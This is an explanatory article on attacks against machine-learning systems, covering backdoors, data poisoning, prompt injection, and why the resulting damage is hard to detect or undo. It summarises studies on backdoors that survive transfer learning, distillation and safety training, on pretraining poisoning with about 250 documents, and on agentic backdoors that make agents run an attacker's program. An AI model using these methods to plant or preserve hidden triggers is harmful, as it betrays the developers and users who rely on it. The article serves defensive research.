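# Why attacks on machine-learning systems are hard to undo, and what AI security assurances can and cannot promise

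## What an attack on a machine-learning system changes, and what undoing it would take

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program's behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. It produces a model, a mathematical function that takes an input (an email, a photograph, a question) and returns an output (spam or not spam, a name, an answer). Spam filters, face-recognition checks and chatbots all run on such models. People attack them to commit fraud or sabotage, among other reasons, and the study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning. After a successful attack, the victim has to work out what it changed and whether the change can be undone, which depends on how a model acquires its behaviour.

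### How training sets the weights

A model contains a large collection of numbers, its weights, which determine the output it gives for any input. The biggest models have billions of them. Before training the weights are more or less random and so is the output. A training program then feeds in an example, measures how wrong the output is with a formula called the loss function, works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts each weight a little in the helpful direction. For a single weight *w* the step is

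*w*(new) = *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss rises as *w* rises, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that keeps the step short. The program repeats this over the whole dataset, often many millions of examples.

Each training example slightly changes a great many weights, and every later training step starts from those changed weights. The final weights contain no record of which examples changed them. Nobody can subtract one example's contribution, because every step after it would have come out differently without it.

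A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, is trained in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model practises predicting the next word or word fragment in text gathered mostly from the web. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as medical questions with good answers. Safety training uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly.

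Deployment comes last, when people start using the model. Its weights normally stay fixed from then on, but the text it reads varies. That text can include the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, documents that the software fetches and sometimes notes from earlier conversations. Different organisations often handle different stages. One company may pretrain a model, a second fine-tune it and a third build a product with it, so the firm that suffers an attack may have had no part in the stage where it happened.

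### The main kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks on training from attacks on a deployed model. In a poisoning attack, which targets training, the attacker corrupts a model by altering the data or the process that trains it. For example, Gmail's spam filter kept learning from incoming mail, and around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead it into letting their later malicious messages through.

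Poisoning can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a small white square, and the model gives any picture containing the square the label the attacker chose. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prefer to treat a trigger as a class of conditional patterns, since known examples include long text templates, topics and cues that work across languages. A defender who searches for one odd word may therefore miss the trigger.

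Evasion leaves training alone. The attacker crafts an input that makes an already trained model err, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign so that an image classifier takes it for a speed-limit sign. Prompt injection, which is specific to language models, places instructions in material that the model reads, so that it follows them instead of its user. If an assistant program reads someone's inbox, an incoming email might contain a line telling the assistant to forward certain messages to the attacker. The trick works because instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel, as text. (Vassilev and colleagues also use the term when the attacker is the user, typing instructions that override the developer's.)

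### Where the effect remains

For the purpose of repair, the moment of the attack matters less than the place where its effect sits once the attacker has gone.

An attack may change the dataset, where a poisoned document remains for whoever trains on it next. Large web datasets are often lists of links, so an attacker may only need to buy one of the listed domains and change the page. Deleting the document protects future models but doesn't repair a model that has already trained on it, because the document's effect is now in the model's weights, which no longer depend on the file.

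An attack can also change a system's stored memory. Some assistants keep notes from one conversation and read them in the next, and many systems look up documents in a retrieval database before answering. A false instruction in either store can steer a model without any change to its weights. Switching to a newer model may not help, since it would read the same notes. An injected instruction that never gets into such a store usually stops having an effect when the conversation ends.

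Repairing a published model does not repair the models derived from it, and the developer may not know who holds them. People fine-tune a published model for their own use, merge its weights with another model's, or train a new model on its outputs. They also share adapters, small sets of extra weights that a user attaches to an existing model. Li and colleagues note that people commonly share adapters and merged weights openly, and they list persistence through further fine-tuning, merging and safety repair among attackers' goals.

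Last, the effect may lie outside the system, in data that has leaked or actions that the system has already taken. Evasion is the clearest example. According to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face checks of ID.me, an identity-verification service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment-benefit fraud. The wigs did not change the face-recognition model, and repairing the model would not reverse the approvals already given.

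A single attack can affect several of these places. An email containing a prompt injection might lead an assistant to save a false instruction, forward a private file and send copies of the same email to everyone in the address book. Clearing the assistant's memory would remove the false instruction but would not undo the sharing of the file or the spread of the email. Guidance for security teams has begun to treat such effects separately. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has separate playbooks for poisoned training data, prompt injection, injected memories and poisoned retrieval data.

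### Why a learned behaviour is harder to fix than a bug

Suppose a billing program charges the wrong fee because a programmer typed "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". An engineer can find the line and correct it, and the update removes the fault for everyone who installs it.

A model has no single line of code that produces a given behaviour. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that researchers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge, and that the result is a web of connections no human can easily decipher. Most backdoors form the same way. The attacker chose the behaviour and wrote the poisoned examples, but training set the weights that produce it, and the attacker may understand those weights no better than the victim does.

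The connections are also dense. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* explains that each neuron (a small unit of calculation) in an ordinary neural network connects to thousands of others. A behaviour can depend on many weights, each of which can also affect many other behaviours. Even if an engineer found the weights behind a backdoor, setting them to zero could therefore disrupt other behaviours that rely on them.

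Attacks on ordinary software can also be hard to undo, since many bugs go unfound for years and a patch does not recover stolen files. Researchers can trace some behaviours of a neural network to particular parts of it. The sparse-circuits work involves training models with far fewer connections to make this easier, but its developers have yet to scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. For the models that most people use, Vassilev and colleagues caution that organisations may be unable to audit weights as they often can open-source code.

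### The four steps of undoing an attack

Security teams have a routine for ordinary break-ins: preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication, recovery and a final review. Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argues in an abstract on a NIST event page (2026) that each phase needs rethinking when the target is a model. In this routine, undoing an attack means noticing it, finding its cause, removing its effect and verifying that the effect is gone.

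Some attacks are easy to notice. Poisoned training data that makes a spam filter worse across the board lowers its accuracy figures. A backdoor does not, because the model does well on every input without the trigger, and ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to contain the trigger. Attacks on deployed systems can be just as hard to notice. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that when someone manipulates a customer-service chatbot into revealing another user's data, the network registers only one more successful request. The attack need not involve malware or a stolen password. A team can catch it only if it has kept other records, such as the logs of prompts, tool use and memory changes listed in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems*.

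A chatbot's strange answer may be an ordinary error, since models make many of those without being attacked. If it is the result of an attack, the cause could lie in the pretraining data, the fine-tuning set, a third-party adapter or a web page the chatbot has just read. If the cause is poisoning, forensic techniques can trace the misbehaviour back to the training examples responsible, but they require an instance of the misbehaviour and access to the training data, which is often unavailable. Few developers of large models publish key details of their data sources, so a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model may have nothing to search. If the dataset was a list of links, the pages may have changed since. Some poisoned examples even have correct labels and look normal to a person who checks them one by one.

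The third step, removal, depends on which part of the system the attack changed. Responders might purge a memory, rebuild a retrieval database or roll back to an earlier version of the model, which helps only if that version predates the attack. If the attack changed the weights, the cleanest remedy is to retrain without the poisoned data, either from scratch or from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the model was trained on that data. This is the exact form of machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. Exact unlearning is very expensive for a large model, and any poisoned examples that the investigators miss stay in the training data.

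Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to reduce the influence of the chosen data. It takes far less computation than retraining but offers weaker guarantees, because the adjustment may leave part of the unwanted behaviour in place or damage abilities the owner wants to keep.

The difference from ordinary software matters most when verifying a repair. The engineer with the billing program can rerun the case that failed and read the corrected line. Rerunning a known trigger on a repaired model shows only that this trigger, in this form, no longer works. A variant might still work, and so might a second backdoor that nobody found. Testing every input is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 sequences of ten words, and real prompts are much longer. A trigger's failure also doesn't show whether the behaviour is gone, since it may remain in the weights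 until further training or a differently worded prompt brings it out. The natural comparison would be with a model that was never trained on the poisoned data, but building one requires the retraining that approximate unlearning is supposed to avoid.

### What an assurance can rest on

An assurance is a claim that a system is secure or that a repair has worked, and its value depends on the grounds for it.

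The easiest way to support a security assurance is to test the system against known attacks. Testers collect published attacks, run them and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker intended. The rate does not show how the system would respond to attacks outside that collection. Vassilev and colleagues add that evaluations describe a model at one moment and may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could do.

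An adaptive attack is harder to withstand because the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence. If a filter blocks a certain phrase, the attacker rewords it or splits it across two messages. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, but concede that this is often difficult and slow. If the researchers fail, that shows only that they couldn't find a way in with the time and skill they had. Most defences in use are empirical, meaning that they are supported by tests against known attacks rather than by proof.

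A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. The limit is part of the threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker can see, change and spend. Tests have threat models too, though testers do not always write them down. A certificate against poisoning might guarantee, for example, that a classifier would give the same answer to a particular input whichever ten training examples an attacker had altered. That guarantee includes attacks nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot cover. It does not cover an attacker who alters eleven examples, or one who changes the input instead, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign.

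## Backdoors that pass into retrained and derived models

Training a large image or language model from scratch takes more data and computing power than most organisations have, so people download someone else's model and adapt it. For images, the usual method is transfer learning. The user keeps most of the model's layers (successive stages of calculation, each working on the output of the one before), replaces the last few and trains those on their own pictures. A backdoor in the downloaded model can survive this training, even if the user's pictures are clean.

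### A traffic-sign classifier retrained for Sweden

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted a backdoor in a network that finds American traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They added training pictures of signs with a sticker the size of a Post-it note, and gave those pictures the wrong labels. One version of the resulting network classified about 90% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without these pictures, so a routine accuracy check would not have exposed the backdoor. They also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

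They then retrained a backdoored network, as an unsuspecting user would, so that it recognised five categories of Swedish sign instead of American ones. They did not change the convolutional layers, which pick out shapes and colours, but trained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. For comparison, they retrained an American-sign network without a backdoor in the same way.

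| Swedish network retrained from | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on pictures with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored network, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

A user comparing the first two networks on ordinary pictures would have picked the backdoored one. The trigger lowered its accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, compared with only 2.5 for the honestly trained network. Gu and colleagues traced the effect to groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the sticker was present. Retraining had not changed that layer, and the same neurons still fired in the Swedish network. When the researchers multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20, accuracy on triggered pictures fell to about 25 points below that of the honestly trained network, which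 matches the 25% drop in the paper's abstract. The strengthened network also did worse on ordinary pictures, so an attacker who strengthens the backdoor too much risks producing a model that nobody wants to use.

The attacker could choose which wrong answer the American network gave, but the sticker mostly just made the Swedish network less accurate. The user had trained the Swedish network's final layers from scratch, so nothing in them tied the sticker to a particular Swedish sign.

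### Backdoors built for the layers that stay frozen

In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) showed how an attacker could get that choice back. Their latent backdoor targets something the published model cannot yet recognise, such as a person who will later be enrolled in a company's face-recognition system. Each layer of a network represents a picture as a list of numbers. The attacker alters the earlier layers so that any picture containing the trigger gets nearly the same representation as a picture of the target person.

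The published model has no label for that person, so testing its answers does not reveal the backdoor. When the customer adds the person as a new label and trains the last layers on clean data, those layers learn to connect the representation with the name. This completes the backdoor, and the model now also gives that name to inputs containing the trigger. The backdoor works as long as the altered layers stay frozen, with their weights unchanged by training. Publishers routinely recommend which layers to freeze, so a dishonest publisher can recommend freezing the altered ones.

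After retraining, the trigger worked on 96.6% of handwritten digits and on 100% of pictures of traffic signs, faces and irises. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was about the same as for models without the backdoor in every task except faces, where it was 91.8% compared with 97.4%. A customer could notice that gap only by comparing the model with one that had no backdoor. Smartphone photographs of American stop signs, the kind of source material a real attacker might gather, were enough for a 100% success rate on a retrained traffic-sign model.

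Yao and colleagues tried four defences, and one of them, retraining more of the network's layers, worked. In a 16-layer face-recognition network with a trigger tied to the fourteenth layer, the attack's success rate dropped to 0% when the customer's training changed any earlier layer. The customer doesn't know which layer the attacker chose, so the safe course is to retrain every layer. But people use transfer learning because they have too little data to do so, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell as more layers were retrained.

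### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

A toy model with one weight for the trigger shows why further training may do so little. Suppose a classifier calculates

score = *w*·*x* + *v*·*t*

where *x* stands for the ordinary features of the input and *w* for their weights. The value of *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not, and *v* is the weight the attacker planted. If *v* is large enough, the trigger decides the answer whatever the rest of the input contains.

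Training changes *v*, like any other weight, in proportion to the gradient ∂*L*/∂*v*. By the chain rule,

∂*L*/∂*v* = (∂*L*/∂score) × *t*

On clean data *t* is always 0, so the gradient on *v* is zero. Training on clean examples therefore changes only *w*, no matter how many there are or how badly the model does on them.

The one thing that shrinks *v* is weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, the planted weight after *k* steps is

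*v*(*k*) = *v*(0) × (1 − ηλ)^*k*

With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, each step removes one millionth of *v*, so about 99% of it remains after 10,000 steps. Halving it would take about 693,000 steps. A defender who knew the trigger could reduce *v* far faster by training on examples with the trigger and the correct label, which make *t* equal to 1 and push *v* down directly. Without knowing the trigger, the defender has no such examples to train on.

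Real networks lose backdoors faster than this. They have no separate input *t* for the trigger and must detect it from the same pixels or words as everything else. In a handwritten-digit network, Gu and colleagues found small first-layer filters that served only to detect the trigger. They found none in the traffic-sign network and suggested that it might build up its trigger detector over several layers. If so, the detector may rely on edge and colour features that also help to recognise ordinary signs. Training that adjusts those shared features can stop the detector from working, which is a plausible reason why the latent backdoor vanished once earlier layers changed.

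Sharing also means that clean inputs can weakly activate the detector. Suppose *t* is 0.01 on ordinary examples instead of 0. Each one then pushes *v* a hundredth as hard as a triggered example with the same error would. If the pushes all go the same way, 10,000 ordinary examples have the effect of 100 triggered ones. How fast a real backdoor fades therefore depends on how much it shares with ordinary behaviour, and that overlap has to be measured. For instance, language-model backdoors planted in pretraining can weaken under clean training, while other language-model backdoors have outlasted safety training.

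### Subliminal learning

A new model can also inherit behavior from an old one without containing any of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student may train on text the teacher generated or learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token (a word or word fragment). Developers use distillation to make small, cheap models that behave like large ones.

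In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that appear unrelated to it, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues largely repeated the procedure, which they describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers give the teacher a standing instruction that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything else. The student trains on the remaining numbers without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "cat", or even "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Other researchers have since found it in Google's Gemma 3, but Nief and colleagues did not see it in Meta's Llama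 3.1.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions, if both began with the same weights. A short calculation for small changes gives the idea. Let θ be the shared starting weights, and let the teacher be θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J*δ, where *J* is the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. Multiplying that movement by δ shows whether it points the teacher's way:

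δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*δ) = η‖*J*δ‖² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so the step cannot move the student away from the teacher. The calculation does not require the input to mention cats, so it also applies to a list of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different *J*, the square no longer appears, and the step could move it towards or away from the teacher. Even with the same starting weights, the movement towards the teacher can be tiny or zero, and the calculation does not show that the trait will ever become visible in the student's answers.

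Cloud's team did not find transfer between models with independent starting points, which was consistent with the theorem. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires a shared starting point because the student must share the internal structures that turned the teacher's bias into a particular pattern of numbers. Tang and colleagues have since found exceptions. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M, a research model with 160 million weights, and compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on unbiased numbers. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and were pretrained on data in a different order, the share fell to 19% and the median gain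 to 0.8 points.

A shared starting model is therefore not necessary, but it made a very large difference in this experiment when students trained on the teacher's numbers. It gave no consistent advantage when they matched the teacher's probabilities instead. The kind of data also matters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

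Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it largely depended on keeping the standing instruction used in training. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that instruction and in 12.9% with no instruction. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, so LoRA isn't essential, but that model is far smaller than the ones Nief's team used.

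Reading the data and deleting suspicious passages may therefore not be enough to protect a developer who trains on another model's outputs. In Pythia, random numbers that only copied how often the biased teacher used each number still produced 40% to 92% of the effect, and a reader would not spot a preference for elephants in such data. The developer has better reason to ask where the teacher came from and to test the finished student. These results don't show that any trait will spread to any model that trains on AI-written text. Most of the experiments concern favourite animals, and Tang's strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language.

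### Backdoors in distilled models

A teacher model's preference for cats can slightly change its output on every prompt, but a backdoor is supposed to change nothing until the trigger appears. If a student is trained only on the teacher's responses to ordinary prompts, its training data may contain no trace of the backdoor. In the earlier toy model, this corresponds to *t* being 0 throughout the student's training.

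*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) distilled six teacher language models into students using a clean, widely used set of instructions. Each teacher had a different existing backdoor meant to make it answer harmful requests. In every student, the trigger worked on fewer than 6% of harmful requests. One teacher had answered 93.3% of these requests when triggered, while its student answered 2.0%. The other five teachers' backdoors had worked only 10% to 37% of the time, so they were a less demanding test.

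The same researchers warn against taking comfort from this, because those attackers had not planned for distillation and had chosen triggers that hardly ever occur in normal text. When De Muri's team designed triggers around the sort of data people use for distillation, the attack's success rate in the students rose to about 60%. Not all of that was due to the backdoor, since students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers to roughly 10% of the requests, or 20% if they had trained on mathematics. The teacher seldom misbehaved during distillation, but its output probabilities slightly favoured the harmful behaviour, and the student learned that bias.

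A student's access to those probabilities greatly affects whether it inherits the backdoor. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used a similar trigger to make teachers refuse ordinary requests. Students that trained on the teacher's written answers refused at most 3% of triggered requests, while students that matched its probabilities on the same prompts refused between 19% and 85.5%. Text records only the token the teacher picked. If a backdoor raises the chance of a refusal from 0.01% to 1%, the text will nearly always look the same, but a student that matches probabilities learns from the hundredfold rise. Customers who see only a commercial chatbot's text are therefore less exposed to this route than developers who download the weights and can read every probability.

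Mansurov and colleagues also tested teachers that had trained on exam-style questions, and found that this knowledge did pass to students through written text. On one science test, the average score of four students rose from 26.3% to 31.1% after they trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. This knowledge probably affects the teacher's output in many places, whereas a backdoor affects it only on inputs related to the trigger.

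Student models can, however, acquire a backdoor if the trigger gets into the distillation data. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) added a rare two-letter string to the end of 150 out of 3,000 prompts and had backdoored teachers answer all of them. Students trained on those answers refused 95% to 97% of triggered inputs. The researchers also trained students without a teacher, using the fixed refusal for the 150 poisoned prompts and human-written answers for the rest. The Llama and Gemma students still refused 87% to 93% of the time, so they needed only the poisoned examples. The smallest student, a Qwen model with half a billion weights, did depend on its teacher and refused about 10% of the time without one.

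A student's backdoor may also differ from its teacher's. Gemma teachers reacted to the string anywhere in an instruction, while their students reacted only when it came at the end. Qwen teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of a prompt refused after almost any two-letter string there, but their students refused after fewer than half of the wrong strings. A developer who knows what triggers the teacher therefore still has to test the student, with the trigger in several positions and with similar strings.

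### Merged, compressed and copied weights

People often merge models by averaging their weights. In the toy model, averaging a backdoored classifier with a clean one halves *v*. If ordinary features move the score by at most 3 points and *v* was 10, the remaining 5 still decides the answer. Averaging with three clean models leaves 2.5, which may not be enough. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, would round a *v* of 10.13 to 10 and hardly affect the trigger, though it could erase a very small weight. These calculations show only that neither operation reliably removes a backdoor. Results for real models vary widely. Earlier work found that a backdoor that passes between languages worked almost perfectly in larger models, but Li and colleagues report that it failed completely in the models they tested, which had 1 to 4 billion weights.

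A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace a backdoored model, and every user gets the new one with their next question. It loses that control when it publishes the weights, because anyone who has downloaded the file can run it offline, copy it or upload it elsewhere under another name. The publisher can delete the original and post a warning, but it cannot delete the copies.

Even identifying the copies is difficult. Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, in 2017 the most popular collection of ready-trained models. Each model's page could list a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file that changes if the file does. They found no hash on 22 of the pages. One popular model had a hash that did not match the file on offer, and none of its 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch. Free scripts could also convert the collection's models for use in at least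 six other software frameworks. Converting a model or fine-tuning it for even one step changes its hash, so a list of known bad hashes would catch only exact copies. Gu and colleagues recommended that model collections require digital signatures, which let a user check who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since. A signature can't show that the model was free of backdoors when the publisher signed it.

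## Poisoning a language model's pretraining data with 250 documents

An attacker who plants a backdoor in a finished model has to get people to download it. Poisoning the pretraining data avoids this step, because developers collect much of that data from the public web, where anyone can publish. The size of these datasets seemed to offer some protection, because an attacker who had to poison a fixed share of the data, say 0.1%, would need to write more text as datasets grew.

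Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights and trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset.

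Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests often can't be measured until fine-tuning has taught the model to answer requests. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

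The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and perplexity rose by more than 200, but it did not work with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table compares 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to reach 0.1% of the training data, for models trained on the usual 20 tokens per weight.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
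|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

### Why the number can matter more than the share

Each time a model trains on a poisoned document, its weights move towards the backdoor. Clean documents do little to reverse that change, as in the toy classifier described earlier, so adding more of them mostly spaces the poisoned documents further apart. The largest model still learned the backdoor, even though it trained on about a billion tokens of clean text for every poisoned document.

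Another possible explanation is that larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples cancels out the dilution. To check, Souly's team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well, so a fourfold change in clean data made little difference even when the model's size stayed the same.

The number of poisoned documents an attack needs probably can't stay constant as datasets keep growing. If training on clean text weakens a backdoor even slowly, long enough gaps between poisoned documents should increase the number needed. Commercial developers pretrain on trillions of tokens, and in a dataset of 10 trillion, 250 documents would be 40 billion tokens apart on average, far more than in any of the experiments.

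Another set of experiments, which needed less compute, used a different behaviour. The researchers resumed pretraining a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights from a halfway checkpoint and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share. However, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when the researchers packed many of them into a batch, the group of examples used for one update of the weights. They suspect that a backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates to learn. Someone scattering pages across the web is unlikely to run into this problem.

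The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. When the researchers increased the clean data for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples hardly changed. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service gave the same result for harmful requests and language switching.

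In the fine-tuning experiment, the extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions, and the number of examples in which the model refused a harmful request always equalled the number of poisoned ones. The experiment therefore shows that adding harmless instructions doesn't dilute the backdoor, but it didn't test whether a large surplus of refusals would.

### The dispute over number and share

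*SilentCall* (2026) supports the view that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. It studied backdoors that make an AI agent, a model that can use software tools, issue hidden tool calls. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, it found no working backdoor below 750 poisoned examples, even where those 750 made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, and near that boundary it depended on the random seed used in training. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, much less than in Souly's fine-tuning runs.

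*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports the opposite. Its attack on Google's Gemma 3 worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000, which is 40% in both cases.

The two results may be compatible. Clean examples barely affect a backdoor with a rare trigger. But if an attack has no trigger and is meant to change a model's ordinary answers, every clean answer to a similar prompt pushes the same weights in the opposite direction, so the ratio of poisoned to clean examples should matter. The number of poisoned examples would then be the better guide to whether a rare-trigger backdoor works, and their share of the training data would be the better guide for general biases. Nobody has yet tested this with the same model and data.

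Even where an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents, 250 is not a universal threshold. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. How a developer trains the model can matter as much as the amount of poisoned data. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 1,000 clean examples and ten poisoned ones, which taught the models to insert a chosen name, place, animal or year into their poems and stories. The attack worked in 43.1% of outputs on average when they trained a small LoRA adapter, but in only 4.7% when they trained all the weights. Mentioning the chosen item five times in each poisoned example instead of once roughly doubled the attack's success rate, while model size had almost no effect.

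### Whether the poison survives later training

Developers don't release a model straight after pretraining, so a backdoor that works then may be gone before anyone uses the model. Souly's team tested part of this by continuing pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps once the German-switching backdoor worked nearly every time. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three mixtures to compare, the researchers declined to say what makes a backdoor last.

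The 250-document study did not test realistic post-training, meaning fine-tuning and safety training, and it describes earlier findings on whether backdoors survive post-training as inconclusive. Backdoors that researchers deliberately trained into models had survived safety training, but they were introduced during fine-tuning. The closest earlier evidence on pretraining came from Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained the models on unpoisoned data using supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely.

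Three of their four attacks left a measurable effect after both stages:

- The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger.
- A second backdoor made models repeat the text they had received, which could include a company's confidential instructions. In models with more than a billion weights, it extracted more of that text than a hand-written request did from clean models.
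- The third attack had no trigger and changed the model's beliefs for every user. Models came to favour one brand over another, or to give false answers such as that California is larger than Texas.

The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist. Poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made them produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern. Safety training also bears more directly on this backdoor than on the others, because it teaches a model to refuse the requests the backdoor is supposed to unlock but includes nothing about random characters.

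The gibberish backdoor survived even when Zhang's team cut the poison to 0.001% of the data. That is a million tokens, a little over twice the amount in Souly's 250 documents, so the simplest backdoor may well persist at close to Souly's amount. But Zhang's team trained every model size on 100 billion tokens, so the amount of poison and its share of the data always changed together. The largest model also trained on less text for its size than Souly's models did.

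In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. The training that followed (supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a round of reinforcement learning on command-line tasks) contained no poison.

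One version of the trigger was a file path containing the name of a particular company, which could appear in a user's request without any action by the attacker. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the malicious command. The attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Another trigger, a rare string of characters hidden in other text, succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts at the end of training. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests.

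Before fine-tuning, the backdoor barely worked, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format and made the backdoor usable. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor.

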